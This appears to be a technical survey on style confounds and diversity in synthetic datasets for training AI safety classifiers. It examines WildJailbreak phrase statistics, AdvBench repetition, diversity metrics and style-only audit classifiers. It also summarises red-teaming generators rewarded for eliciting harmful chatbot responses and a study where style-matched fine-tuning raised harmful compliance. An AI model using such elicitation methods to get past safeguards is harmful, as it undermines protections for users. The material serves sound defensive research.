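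The chat format applies to both harmful and benign generation, so it doesn't create a style confound by itself. But it concentrates each class on the few phrasings that its instruction makes most likely. A small difference between the two instructions can then become a large difference between the two sets of prompts.

### Phrase counts in WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak used separate instructions for each class, and the resulting difference in phrasing is measurable. An appendix to *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists the 25 most frequent three-word phrases in each of the dataset's four components. "How can I" occurs 7,466 times in the direct benign prompts. It is not on the list for the direct harmful prompts, where the 25th phrase occurs 415 times, so it can occur no more often than that. Both components contain 50,050 prompts, so the phrase is at least about 18 times as common in the benign prompts.

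"Provide me with," by contrast, occurs 1,900 times in the direct harmful prompts and at most 478 times in the benign ones.

| Phrase | Component | Benign occurrences | Harmful occurrences | Class with the higher rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how can I | Direct | 7,466 | 415 or fewer | Benign, about 18 times or more |
| how do I | Direct | 3,503 | 415 or fewer | Benign, 8.4 times or more |
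| can you provide | Direct | 3,905 | 1,208 | Benign, 3.2 times |
| on how to | Direct | 1,130 | 3,279 | Harmful, 2.9 times |
| provide me with | Direct | 478 or fewer | 1,900 | Harmful, about 4 times or more |
| you are a | Adversarial | 17,159 | 15,371 | Benign, 1.2 times |
| a world where | Adversarial | 5,315 | 6,485 | Harmful, 1.2 times |
| imagine you are | Adversarial | 11,588 | 6,668 | Benign, 1.8 times |
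| I want you | Adversarial | 3,424 | 9,141 | Harmful, 2.5 times |

These are counts of occurrences, not prompts, and one prompt can contain the same phrase twice. At most 15% of the direct benign prompts contain "how can I", so a classifier that relied on that phrase alone would miss most of them. But nine of the 25 most common phrases in the benign prompts start with "how", "what", "where" or "why", while none of the top 25 in the harmful prompts starts with a question word. Those nine phrases occur 24,152 times in total.

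A rough calculation suggests how much this could help a classifier. It assumes that each of those occurrences is in a different prompt, and that the harmful prompts contain each of the nine phrases 415 times, the most the list allows. A rule that labels a prompt benign if it contains any of the nine, and harmful otherwise, would then be right about 70% of the time, even though it ignores everything else in the prompt. The real figure could be higher or lower.

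The examples are a likely source of the pattern. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists 15 prompts used to generate the direct benign component, and six of them begin with "How can I" or "How do I". None of the 12 prompts that illustrate the harmful categories begins this way, but five contain "provide". The pattern is less common in the finished data than in the examples, as in most of the benchmarks that Parmar and colleagues studied. The two openings account for 40% of the benign examples, while the corresponding phrases appear in at most 22% of the benign prompts.

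The phrase lists aren't enough to prove where the pattern came from. GPT-4 may tend to phrase harmless requests as questions whatever its examples look like. The filter that removed overlapping direct harmful prompts may also have deleted some that contained "how can I".

For the adversarial components, the researchers applied the same collection of jailbreak tactics to harmful and benign prompts. The harmful and benign adversarial lists share at least 14 of their 25 most common phrases, while the two direct lists share three. "You are a" and "a world where", which typically set up a role or a fictional scene, occur at nearly the same rate in harmful and benign adversarial prompts.

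Some differences remain. "I want you" is 2.5 times as common in the harmful prompts, perhaps because the direct requests underlying them were already more often commands. "Imagine you are" is 1.8 times as common in the benign prompts, which fits the thinning of such openings in the harmful component. The largest gap among these phrases is far smaller than the gap for "how can I". Giving both classes the same wrappers seems to have made their wording much more similar, although the adversarial prompts are also longer than the direct ones and differ from them in other ways.

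### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

Benchmarks with only harmful prompts can have templates too. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) combined HarmBench with AdvBench, another widely used collection of harmful requests, and extracted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. These included "without getting caught", "commit identity theft", "social media post" and "step-by-step instructions".

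These phrases would mislead a classifier to different degrees. "Commit identity theft" names a harmful act, but could also appear in a question about preventing it. "Without getting caught" suggests that the writer is hiding something, though it could be something harmless, such as a surprise party. "Step-by-step instructions" is almost no evidence of intent, since people also ask for them when assembling furniture. If a developer combines these benchmarks with a benign set that contains few requests for instructions, the classifier will treat a request for a tutorial as suspicious.

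Golchin and Wetter also looked for near-duplicates by measuring the similarity of every pair of prompts within each dataset. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Even at 0.95, more than 45% of the AdvBench prompts had one. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

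A maths problem usually takes several sentences and has its own names, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench request is a single short sentence. Short requests have less room to differ, so length probably explains part of the gap. It can't easily explain all of it, because HarmBench also consists largely of short requests and has far fewer near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter also argue that real attackers rarely use such open language. This is plausible for people trying to get past a filter, but their comparison set is maths problems rather than logged attacks, so the audit doesn't show how real harmful requests are phrased.

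Knowing who wrote AdvBench's prompts helps explain their repetition, but later papers disagree about this. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code, calls the prompts hand-curated. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guard models and other filters, describes them as model-written. According to an appendix in the original paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests themselves. They then repeatedly gave five of these, chosen at random, to an uncensored version of the Vicuna chatbot and asked for ten new ones.

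At ten prompts per round, producing 520 prompts would take 52 rounds, and each of the 50 original requests would be used as an example about five times. With so few examples reused so often, it is not surprising that so many of the results resemble one another. Choosing examples at random each round helps only if the collection is varied.

### When a style appears only in harmless training data

The studies so far measure templates in the data but not their effect on a safety system. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., June 2025) comes closer, although it concerns chatbots rather than guard models. It tested what happens when a chatbot learns from harmless instructions that all have the same style.

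The researchers took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca and made several versions of each. One kept the original, varied wording, and another reduced the instruction to its bare content. The others asked for a list or a poem, either at the beginning ("Create a list to") or at the end ("by writing a poem"). They fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter chatbot Llama 3.1 on the original version and on each list and poem version, mixing in different shares of the bare instructions. They then tested each copy on 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, rewritten in the same styles, and repeated the experiment three times.

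Fine-tuning made the chatbot comply with more harmful requests in every style, even though all the training instructions were harmless. The increase was largest when the harmful request matched the style of the training data. For example, a chatbot trained on list instructions became especially likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and the same happened with poems. It made little difference whether the style came at the beginning or the end. The original, varied instructions did the least damage overall, and mixing in more of the bare instructions largely removed the extra risk for matching styles.

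Xiao and colleagues suggest that the chatbot learns to associate a style with harmless intent when it sees that style only in harmless requests. Similarly, in the direct half of WildJailbreak, questions that start with "how can I" are nearly always benign. A guard model trained on this data could become too lenient towards harmful questions with that opening. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot was learning both to recognize requests for lists and poems and to write them, while a guard model only assigns a label.

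The researchers also found a remedy that takes only 50 extra training examples. They fine-tuned chatbots on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and added 50 safety examples, in which the right response was to refuse. For Llama 3.1, training on poem instructions alone increased compliance with harmful poem requests by 39.4 percentage points. Adding the safety examples in their original, varied wording reduced the increase to 16.6 points. When the safety examples were rewritten as requests for poems, compliance was 1.5 points lower than before the fine-tuning.

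Matching the style mattered less for lists, where compliance ended 3.2 points below its original level after safety examples in varied wording and 3.6 points below after list-style ones. On poems, Google's Gemma 3 showed the same contrast as Llama, with compliance rising 19.4 points after the varied safety examples and falling 0.6 points after the matched ones. There were only 0.5% as many safety examples (50) as harmless instructions, which suggests that a dataset doesn't need equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in every style to prevent the worst of the problem. Xiao and colleagues didn't train a guard model, so they didn't test whether so few examples would be enough for one.

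Another of their results is harder to interpret. They removed the style from existing harmful requests, so that "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents", and found that 32 of 36 chatbots complied more often with the full version. But the short version is hardly a request, so a chatbot might fail to give a harmful answer because it isn't clear what the user wants. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it compares chatbots on the same requests and changes only the training data.

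### Trying the instructions on a small batch

Parmar and colleagues recommend giving writers many varied examples, rephrasing some of them with a model, or showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool. The same methods should help with a generator, but if the pool grows by adding the generator's own prompts, the most common templates will also become the most common examples. Real prompts are a safer source, as long as both classes have them.

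Before generating anything, a developer can compare the openings, lengths and sentence types of the harmful and benign examples. With five or ten examples per class, this takes a few minutes. For WildJailbreak, the comparison would have shown that six benign examples began with "How can I" or "How do I" and that possibly no harmful ones did.

The next step is to generate a small batch for each class and count the most frequent phrases. If "how can I" appeared at the rates implied by WildJailbreak's counts, 200 benign prompts would contain it about 30 times and 200 harmful prompts at most about twice. The developer could see a gap that large without any statistics, and at that stage could fix it by rewriting a few examples instead of repairing 100,000 prompts.

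It is better to add harmful examples that begin with "How can I" and benign ones that are commands, and then run the small batch again, than to add a line such as "do not begin with 'How can I'" to the benign instruction. With that line, the generator may switch to its next most probable opening, perhaps "What is the best way to", which would be just as easy for a classifier to learn. Banning the phrase would also remove a natural way of asking for help from the benign class.

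## Measuring the diversity of generated prompts

Counting phrases in a small batch shows which wordings recur. To describe a whole dataset, developers usually use a diversity score, which summarizes the texts in one number. These scores can show that a generator is repeating itself, but not whether style predicts the label. A dataset can become more diverse and more confounded at the same time.

### Six scores, worked out for four prompts

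Take four invented prompts:

- how can I clean a rug
- how can I clean a pan
- how can I fix a bike
- how can I fix a lamp

| Score | Calculation | Result for the four prompts | Varied text scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct trigrams | Different three-word sequences ÷ all three-word sequences | 9 ÷ 16 = 0.56 | Higher |
| Trigram entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each trigram's share of the total | 3.0 bits | Higher |
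| Compression ratio | Original size ÷ compressed size | About 1.7 | Lower |
| Self-BLEU | Average word overlap of each prompt with the others | 0.76 | Lower |
| Mean pairwise similarity | Average similarity of all pairs of embeddings | 0.53 | Lower |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of prompts | 2.5 | Higher |

The four prompts contain four trigrams each, 16 in total. "How can I" occurs four times, four other trigrams occur twice each, and four occur once each, so there are nine different trigrams. Their entropy is 3 bits, compared with 4 bits if all 16 were different.

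A compression program saves space by replacing repeated text with a pointer to an earlier copy. If a pointer takes as much space as a word, the 24 words above shrink to 14 units, a compression ratio of 1.7. Real programs such as gzip work on characters and add a fixed overhead, so their ratios mean little for a text this short.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. In the version that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines, Self-BLEU compares each prompt with the rest of the dataset as the reference. For the rug prompt, the other three prompts contain 5 of its 6 words, 4 of its 5 two-word sequences, 3 of its 4 three-word sequences and 2 of its 3 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of those fractions is 0.76, and each of the other three prompts has the same score.

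The last two scores need an embedding model. Suppose it gives a similarity of 0.8 to two prompts about the same task (cleaning or fixing) and 0.4 to any other pair. The average similarity over the six pairs is then 0.53. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, uses a four-by-four matrix of the similarities, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the matrix by four gives eigenvalues of 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, and the exponential of their entropy is 2.5. This is an effective number, meaning that the four prompts are about as varied as two and a half completely dissimilar ones. The score for four prompts ranges from 1 if they are identical to 4 if they have nothing in common.

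### What each score misses

Copying each of the four prompts once, to make a set of eight, halves the share of distinct trigrams to 0.28. Trigram entropy and the Vendi score don't change, because the proportions are the same, so a developer can't rely on either to find exact duplicates. The share of distinct trigrams can also mislead, because it tends to fall as a dataset grows and common phrases recur, even if the generator hasn't become more repetitive.

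*Beyond Surface Alignment* also gives a corrected version, which divides the number of different sequences by the number expected from random draws. The correction works for single words but barely changes the score for longer sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion possible word pairs, so 500,000 random draws would produce about 499,950 different pairs, and dividing by that number is almost the same as dividing by 500,000.

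All four word-based scores miss templates that keep their grammar but change their words. Replacing each word with its part of speech and compressing the resulting sequence partly fixes this. Separately, gzip only matches text against the previous 32,000 characters or so, so its result depends partly on the order of the prompts.

The problem with mean pairwise similarity is that it changes little as an already diverse dataset becomes more diverse. Suppose a large dataset uses several equally common templates that have nothing in common. Going from four templates to eight raises the average dissimilarity only from 0.75 to 0.875, and it can never exceed 1, whereas the Vendi score doubles from 4 to 8.

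Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They distinguish variety (how many categories a dataset contains), balance (how evenly it covers them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). For each property, they built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, and checked whether a score put the five in the right order. They recommend against mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, because several alternatives beat it on all three properties. Graph Entropy did best, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the correct order, and the Vendi score reached 0.77.

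The Vendi score may still be the more practical choice, because Graph Entropy is hard to interpret. In a demonstration in *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), mixing scientific abstracts into news texts raised the Vendi score from 90 to 138, while Graph Entropy fell from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5. The benchmark's Wikipedia datasets also varied only in topic, so they don't show which score works best for style.

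The choice of embedding model can matter more than the choice of formula. *emb-diversity* compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model that captures meaning, mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model-written ones. With an embedding model trained to capture style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model-written ones. A developer who used only the first embedding model would conclude that the two sets were equally diverse.

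### Which scores agree, and why length has to match

Many of these scores are partly redundant. Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, computed them for news summaries by six language models and for texts by journalists. The compression ratio was moderately to highly correlated with most of the scores based on word sequences, and it is much faster to compute. Self-BLEU and a similarity score based on embeddings were only weakly correlated with it, but the similarity score hardly distinguished human writing from model writing. The researchers recommend reporting the compression ratio for words and for parts of speech, self-BLEU, and a count of long phrases that recur across texts. The part-of-speech ratio showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

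Self-BLEU often takes too long to compute on a large dataset. Researchers estimated that it and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. Computing it on a random sample of a few thousand prompts from each class is a reasonable substitute.

They also found that text length can distort the comparison enough to reverse it. The full news articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62. GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36, and this lower ratio makes GPT-4 look more varied than the journalists. After the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article, the ratios were 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for GPT-4, which makes the journalists look slightly more varied.

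The number of texts affects the compression ratio too. Among five instruction sets, the human-written Dolly had the lowest ratio, at 2.58, and Open Assistant's was 2.89. When the sets had the same number of instructions and the same lengths, Open Assistant's ratio fell to 2.37 and Dolly's rose to 2.83. The model-generated Alpaca was more repetitive than either in both comparisons.

Truncation discards any repetition near the end of a text, and adding a shorter source means recalculating everything. In a safety dataset, truncation would also hide a difference in length between harmful and benign prompts, which is itself a possible style confound. Developers should therefore report the average length of each class before truncating.

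### The gap between model-written and human text

Language models tend to write less varied text than people, even when length is taken into account. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares responses by people and by models of several sizes. The models' responses were about three times as long, but their vocabulary was less diverse, averaging 79.6 against 89.2. Larger models' responses were no more diverse than smaller models'. Diversity of meaning differed only slightly (0.95 against 0.97), which fits the pattern in the essays.

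Newer models still produce less varied text than people do. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), recent instruction-tuned models use a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older ones, while *New York Times* opening paragraphs were about as varied in 2025 as in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that stories written by people resemble one another less than stories written by models from the same prompts.

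Some of the narrowing happens when developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that the output diversity of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, fell after fine-tuning on example answers, again after training on preferences, and again after reinforcement learning.

But the gap doesn't come only from chatbot training. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave three families of open models the first few tokens of passages from the models' training data and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. By an entropy-based measure, OLMo's training data had the equivalent of 339 distinguishable continuations. OLMo's continuations had the equivalent of 297 when it sampled from its full range of predictions and 219 when it always chose the most probable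 token. The other two families also produced less diverse continuations than their training data under every sampling method.

In a dataset with real benign prompts and synthetic harmful ones, the harmful class will therefore probably have the narrower range of styles. A classifier can learn to recognize the few styles the generator keeps using, even though it reads one prompt at a time and can't detect low diversity directly.

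### Diversity and confounding are different quantities

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and each class uses four equally common templates. In the first version of the dataset, the classes share no templates, so there are eight in total and the entropy of style, H(S), is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the label Y is known, only four templates are possible, so H(S|Y) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The mutual information I(S;Y) is the difference, 1 bit, which is all the information a label with two equally likely values can carry, so the template always reveals the label.

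In the second version, both classes use the same four templates. H(S) and H(S|Y) are both 2 bits, so I(S;Y) is zero, and knowing the template does not help predict the label.

| | No shared templates | Same four templates |
|---|---|---|
| Style entropy within each class | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Style entropy of the whole dataset, H(S) | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information with the label, I(S;Y) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
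| Best accuracy from the template alone | 100% | 50% |

The confounded dataset has the higher overall diversity score, so a developer who compared only overall scores would choose the wrong version. Comparing only the scores within each class would show no difference between the two.

An attempt to increase diversity can create a confound. Suppose the developer of the second dataset decides that the harmful prompts are too repetitive and adds four new templates to that class alone, so that it uses eight equally often. Overall entropy rises from 2 bits to 2.81, but the mutual information between template and label also rises, from zero to 0.31 bits. A rule that labels the new templates harmful and everything else benign would be right 75% of the time.

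If a different model generates each class, the classes may share no templates, because models differ in the patterns they repeat. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) gave the same intents to pairs of models that imitate chatbot users, each trained on a different set of conversations. A classifier identified which of the two models had written a conversation 63% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

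Diversity scores therefore have to be computed both per class and across classes. With entropy, a developer calculates the score for the whole dataset and subtracts the average of the two class scores, weighted by class size. The Vendi score allows the same comparison using logarithms:

log₂(Vendi score of the whole dataset) − average of log₂(Vendi score of each class)

If any two templates are either identical or completely dissimilar, the dataset with no shared templates has a Vendi score of 8, and each of its classes has a score of 4. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 3 and 2, a difference of 1 bit. Friedman and Dieng prove that the combined score of completely dissimilar groups is the geometric mean of the groups' scores, multiplied by the exponential of the entropy of their relative sizes. For two equal groups, that multiplier is 2. When both classes share the same four templates,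 all the scores are 4 and the difference is zero.

This use of the Vendi score follows from the mathematics, but it isn't an established test for safety datasets. The score also depends on what the embedding model captures. If the model represents meaning, a large difference could reflect different topics, so a style model is the better choice. Chance alone will also produce some difference in a finite sample. Shuffling the labels at random and repeating the calculation shows how much.

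### Diversity scores for WildJailbreak

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports diversity scores for each of WildJailbreak's four components. One of these scores is the mean segmental type-token ratio, which is the share of distinct words in each fixed-length segment of text, averaged over all segments.

| Component | Trigram entropy (bits) | Segmental type-token ratio | Distinct word pairs | Distinct trigrams |
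|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benign | 15.91 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Direct harmful | 17.40 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial benign | 20.10 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial harmful | 20.00 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The direct harmful prompts are more varied than the direct benign ones on every score. The difference in trigram entropy is 1.49 bits, equivalent to about 2.8 times as many equally common trigrams. Both components have the same number of prompts, so that number can't explain the gap. The paper doesn't give average lengths alongside the scores, so length could explain part of it, but the segmental ratio, which is less sensitive to length, also shows a gap.

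Removing overlapping prompts only from the harmful set probably contributed to the gap in diversity, as did the similar openings of the benign examples. If so, the gap partly reflects how the dataset was built and is weak evidence of how varied real harmful requests are.

The harmful and benign adversarial prompts have nearly the same scores, differing by only 0.1 bits in trigram entropy. This is consistent with both classes having the same wrappers but doesn't prove it, since two classes with no templates in common can also have equal scores. The phrase counts are better evidence, because the adversarial classes share far more of their most common trigrams than the direct classes do.

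Scoring each pair of classes together would have answered the question more directly. If the two direct classes contained equal numbers of trigrams, their combined entropy would lie between 16.7 bits, the average of their separate entropies, and 17.7 bits, the value if they shared no trigrams. Topic as well as style would affect that figure, because trigrams include the names of the things people ask about.

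### Why generators rewarded for success repeat themselves

Some developers train a generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its prompt gets a harmful response from a target chatbot. Perez and colleagues' repetitive "invisible" questions came from this kind of training.

The reward encourages the repetition. Suppose one kind of prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. A generator that writes equal numbers of both succeeds 85% of the time, but it can reach 90% by writing only the first kind. Training therefore favours dropping the second kind, even though a dataset needs both. As the first kind becomes more common, the generator also tries fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to discover others that work.

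*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) explains why common methods for making generated prompts more diverse often fall short. Developers can add a bonus for novelty, or train the generator to produce prompts in proportion to their reward rather than only those with the highest reward. Both help, but the generator still tends to settle on kinds of prompt that are easy to find, and may produce many rewordings of a single request. The target chatbot and the classifier that judges its responses stay the same throughout training, so a prompt that worked once keeps getting the same reward.

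Their own method periodically retrains the target to refuse the prompts found so far. Those prompts then stop earning a reward, so the generator has to look for others. In their experiments, the prompts covered a wider range of harmful categories, and training took about 6% longer.

In a labelled dataset, this kind of collapse usually affects only the harmful class, because only harmful prompts need a generator that is rewarded for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The harmful prompts end up with a few templates that the benign ones lack. Measuring diversity separately for each class would reveal the repetition. Adding benign prompts with the same templates would remove the link between template and label, but the dataset would still lack the kinds of attack that the generator never found.

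### What happened when steered text replaced real examples

Few studies check whether diversity in generated safety data improves the classifier trained on it. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, although they generated chatbot responses rather than prompts. They wanted to train detectors for four faults: answers that contradict a source document (unfaithfulness), toxic language, invented facts (hallucination), and excessive agreement with the user (sycophancy).

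Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers compared the activations for 128 pairs of faulty and acceptable responses to derive a direction that represents the fault. They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's activations at each step of writing. A larger multiple pushes the model harder towards the fault. They tried four ways of finding the direction, on versions of OLMo-2 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

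Stronger steering generally produced more of the intended fault but less coherent text. It also made the responses more alike. In seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, diversity across the whole set, measured by compression, fell sharply as steering increased. Vocabulary within a single response usually declined much less, so someone reading the responses one at a time could have missed the problem. Responses also mostly got shorter for the smaller model and longer for the larger one.

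To test the data, the researchers replaced the faulty responses in each training set with generated ones and kept the original acceptable responses. They trained a detector on each version and tested it on the original, unsteered test data. For comparison, they trained one detector per fault on the original data and another on faulty responses they got by prompting the model. In the main experiment, they steered every layer of the smaller model, with 28 configurations for each fault. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random faulty response above a random acceptable one.

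| Fault | Original data | Prompting | Best steering result | Steering runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | Below prompting | 0 of 28 |

Another 24 runs, all for unfaithfulness, steered a single layer, and 12 of them beat prompting. In total, 41 of 136 configurations (30%) beat prompting. The best steering result was higher than prompting for three of the four faults, but the gain for hallucination was negligible. This comparison favours steering because it sets the best of many steering runs against a single prompting run. No steered dataset matched the original data.

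The detectors did best when the generated responses balanced coherence, diversity and success at producing the fault. Configurations that produced the fault more reliably tended to yield worse detectors. The researchers recommend choosing a configuration by the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

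The evidence for including diversity is positive but modest. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of success and coherence had almost no correlation with the detector's performance (−0.05). Adding a score for distinct word sequences raised the correlation to 0.27, but coherence alone reached 0.60. In the single-layer runs, the three-part measure had much higher correlations, between 0.62 and 0.65.

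Replacing only the faulty responses also linked each response's source to its label, because every faulty response in the new training sets came from a steered model and every acceptable one came from the original data. A detector could partly rely on unusual lengths or other signs of steering, which would not help it with unsteered test responses. Deshpande and colleagues warn that detectors may overfit to such signs, but their diversity scores cover only the generated class, so the scores can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the mismatch in sources. Generating the acceptable responses with the same model, steered away from the fault, would reduce the mismatch and make the effect of diversity easier to isolate.

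## Checking whether style alone predicts the label

Diversity scores don't measure whether a prompt's style predicts its label. A developer can test this before training a guard by training a few small classifiers on inputs that keep each prompt's style but as little of its content as possible. If any of them does better than chance, style carries some information about the label.

### Five classifiers, from length to masked text

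The features should run from crude to rich, so that the developer can see where the label becomes predictable.

| What the classifier sees | Example of a link it would catch |
|---|---|
| Length in characters and words | Harmful prompts are longer because only their instruction asks for detail |
| Punctuation and capital letters | Most benign prompts end in a question mark |
| First three words | Many benign prompts open with "How can I" |
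| Sequences of parts of speech | Harmful prompts open with a verb and an article, whatever the verb |
| Full text with topic words masked | Harmful prompts contain "on how to" somewhere in the sentence |

Logistic regression is enough for each row. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features, so the developer can see from the weights which features matter. Length can be used without any training, as in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which uses the character count of XSTest's prompts as a baseline. A single weight on length misses the case where harmful prompts are either very short or very long and benign ones fall in between. The developer can catch this case by sorting the lengths into bands and giving each band its own weight.

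The baseline for a style-only classifier is the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the larger class. An accuracy of 80% would be alarming in the direct half of WildJailbreak, where the classes are equal in size, but would mean little for GPT-4's direct prompts in WildGuardMix, 77% of which are harmful. AUROC is worth reporting alongside accuracy because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the class balance.

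A style classifier can score far below a full model and still beat guessing by a wide margin, and a guard could exploit the same style cues. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) covers documents with security markings such as SECRET. It reports that a classifier given only their length scored well below every other model, and takes this as confirmation that length is not a reliable proxy for sensitivity. That comparison alone does not show whether length predicts sensitivity better than guessing.

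Near-duplicate prompts should stay on the same side of the train-test split, because a classifier that has seen one paraphrase of a request in training can score well on another by recognizing the request. If every template occurs under only one label, however, keeping each template on one side of the split hides the link between template and label that the developer wants to find. Both a random split and a split by template are worth running, since the first shows how much a guard could gain from the templates in this dataset and the second shows whether the style carries over to new ones. With only a few hundred prompts, an AUROC of 0.55 could be luck. Shuffling the labels and refitting many times shows how high an AUROC chance alone can produce.

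*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) ran a similar audit on 14 benchmarks, mostly tests of truthfulness and inference. It used six features: the number of negations, whether the text opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the share of distinct words. TruthfulQA pairs each question with a true and a false answer. A logistic regression given only the answers' six features labelled 68.9% of them correctly, against 50% for guessing. Removing the negation count lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point.

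Two benchmarks with model-written false answers were worse. On HaluEval QA the AUROC was 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. HaluBench reuses 10,000 of those examples, and the labels there are about as predictable (0.971). On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the six features reached 0.821 and word count alone reached 0.710, so a developer who checked only length would have missed much of the problem.

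Public safety datasets look no better. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the presence of words and word pairs in each text reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them. This result is harder to interpret because the words also reveal the topic. A safety label should depend on what a prompt asks for, so the prompt's full text should predict the label to some extent. The developer has to hide the topic to find out how much of the score comes from style.

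### Masking the topic words

Researchers who identify authors have the same problem, because they want to recognize a writer regardless of topic. One of their methods, TextDistortion, replaces rare or topic-specific words with uniform symbols. The more selective *POSNoise* (2020) keeps a fixed list of words that reveal little about the topic, such as pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and contractions, and replaces topic words with their parts of speech. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), POSNoise outperformed TextDistortion in 34 of 42 comparisons.

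A simplified version turns the two flatmate prompts from the start into these:

- VERB a ADJ NOUN that VERB my NOUN to VERB me her NOUN NOUN.
- hey, how do i VERB my NOUN VERB my NOUN NOUN?

Masking removes the passwords but leaves the command, the question, the greeting and the missing capital. It also leaves the difference between "her" and "my", which is most of the difference in intent. Masked text therefore still contains more than style, and a score above chance doesn't prove a confound. The developer should check which features have the largest weights. If they are pronouns, the classifier may be using a legitimate signal, but "hey" and a question mark would be hard to defend.

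Masking can also remove too much. "Use" and "utilize" differ in register, but both become VERB. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, shows how much the effect varies. On a corpus of *Guardian* articles, masking all common nouns barely changed how accurately a model identified authors across topics (70.4% to 69.1%). On IMDB1M, a corpus from a single domain, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, though some of that loss may have come from removing topic cues too. Masking only proper nouns raised the *Guardian* score to 80.3%, and they are the safest words to remove, according to the survey. A cautious developer could run the audit once with proper nouns masked and once with all topic words masked. The drop in score between the two runs comes from topic and word choice together, and masking can't separate them.

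Part-of-speech taggers make more mistakes on misspelt, lower-case or encoded text. If such text is more common in one class, the classifier can use those mistakes to predict the label. The classifier should also be a simple model that counts words and tags. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) leaves the input to its neural models unmasked, because replacing words with tags would disrupt what those models had learned about language.

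Words that name the label need a separate count, because masking hides them. Generators tend to include the name of their assigned label in the text. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) found that 79% to 91% of synthetic patent texts mention a category name, compared with 50% of real ones. The equivalent in a safety dataset would be harmful prompts that contain "illegally" or "unethical", words that people with something to hide have little reason to use. An audit of the data can find such a cue, but it can't show that a trained model uses it. In the patent experiment, most of the benefit of the synthetic data remained when the researchers masked the category names and retrained, so the classifier had not depended on them much.

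### Finding the phrases responsible

Suppose the masked-text classifier scores well above chance. To see which phrases are responsible, the developer can test them one at a time with a formula from Gardner and colleagues:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times a phrase occurs, p is the share of those occurrences in one class, and p0 is the share expected if the phrase were unrelated to the label. With two classes of equal size, p0 is 0.5. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p, so z is the difference between p and p0 as a multiple of that size.

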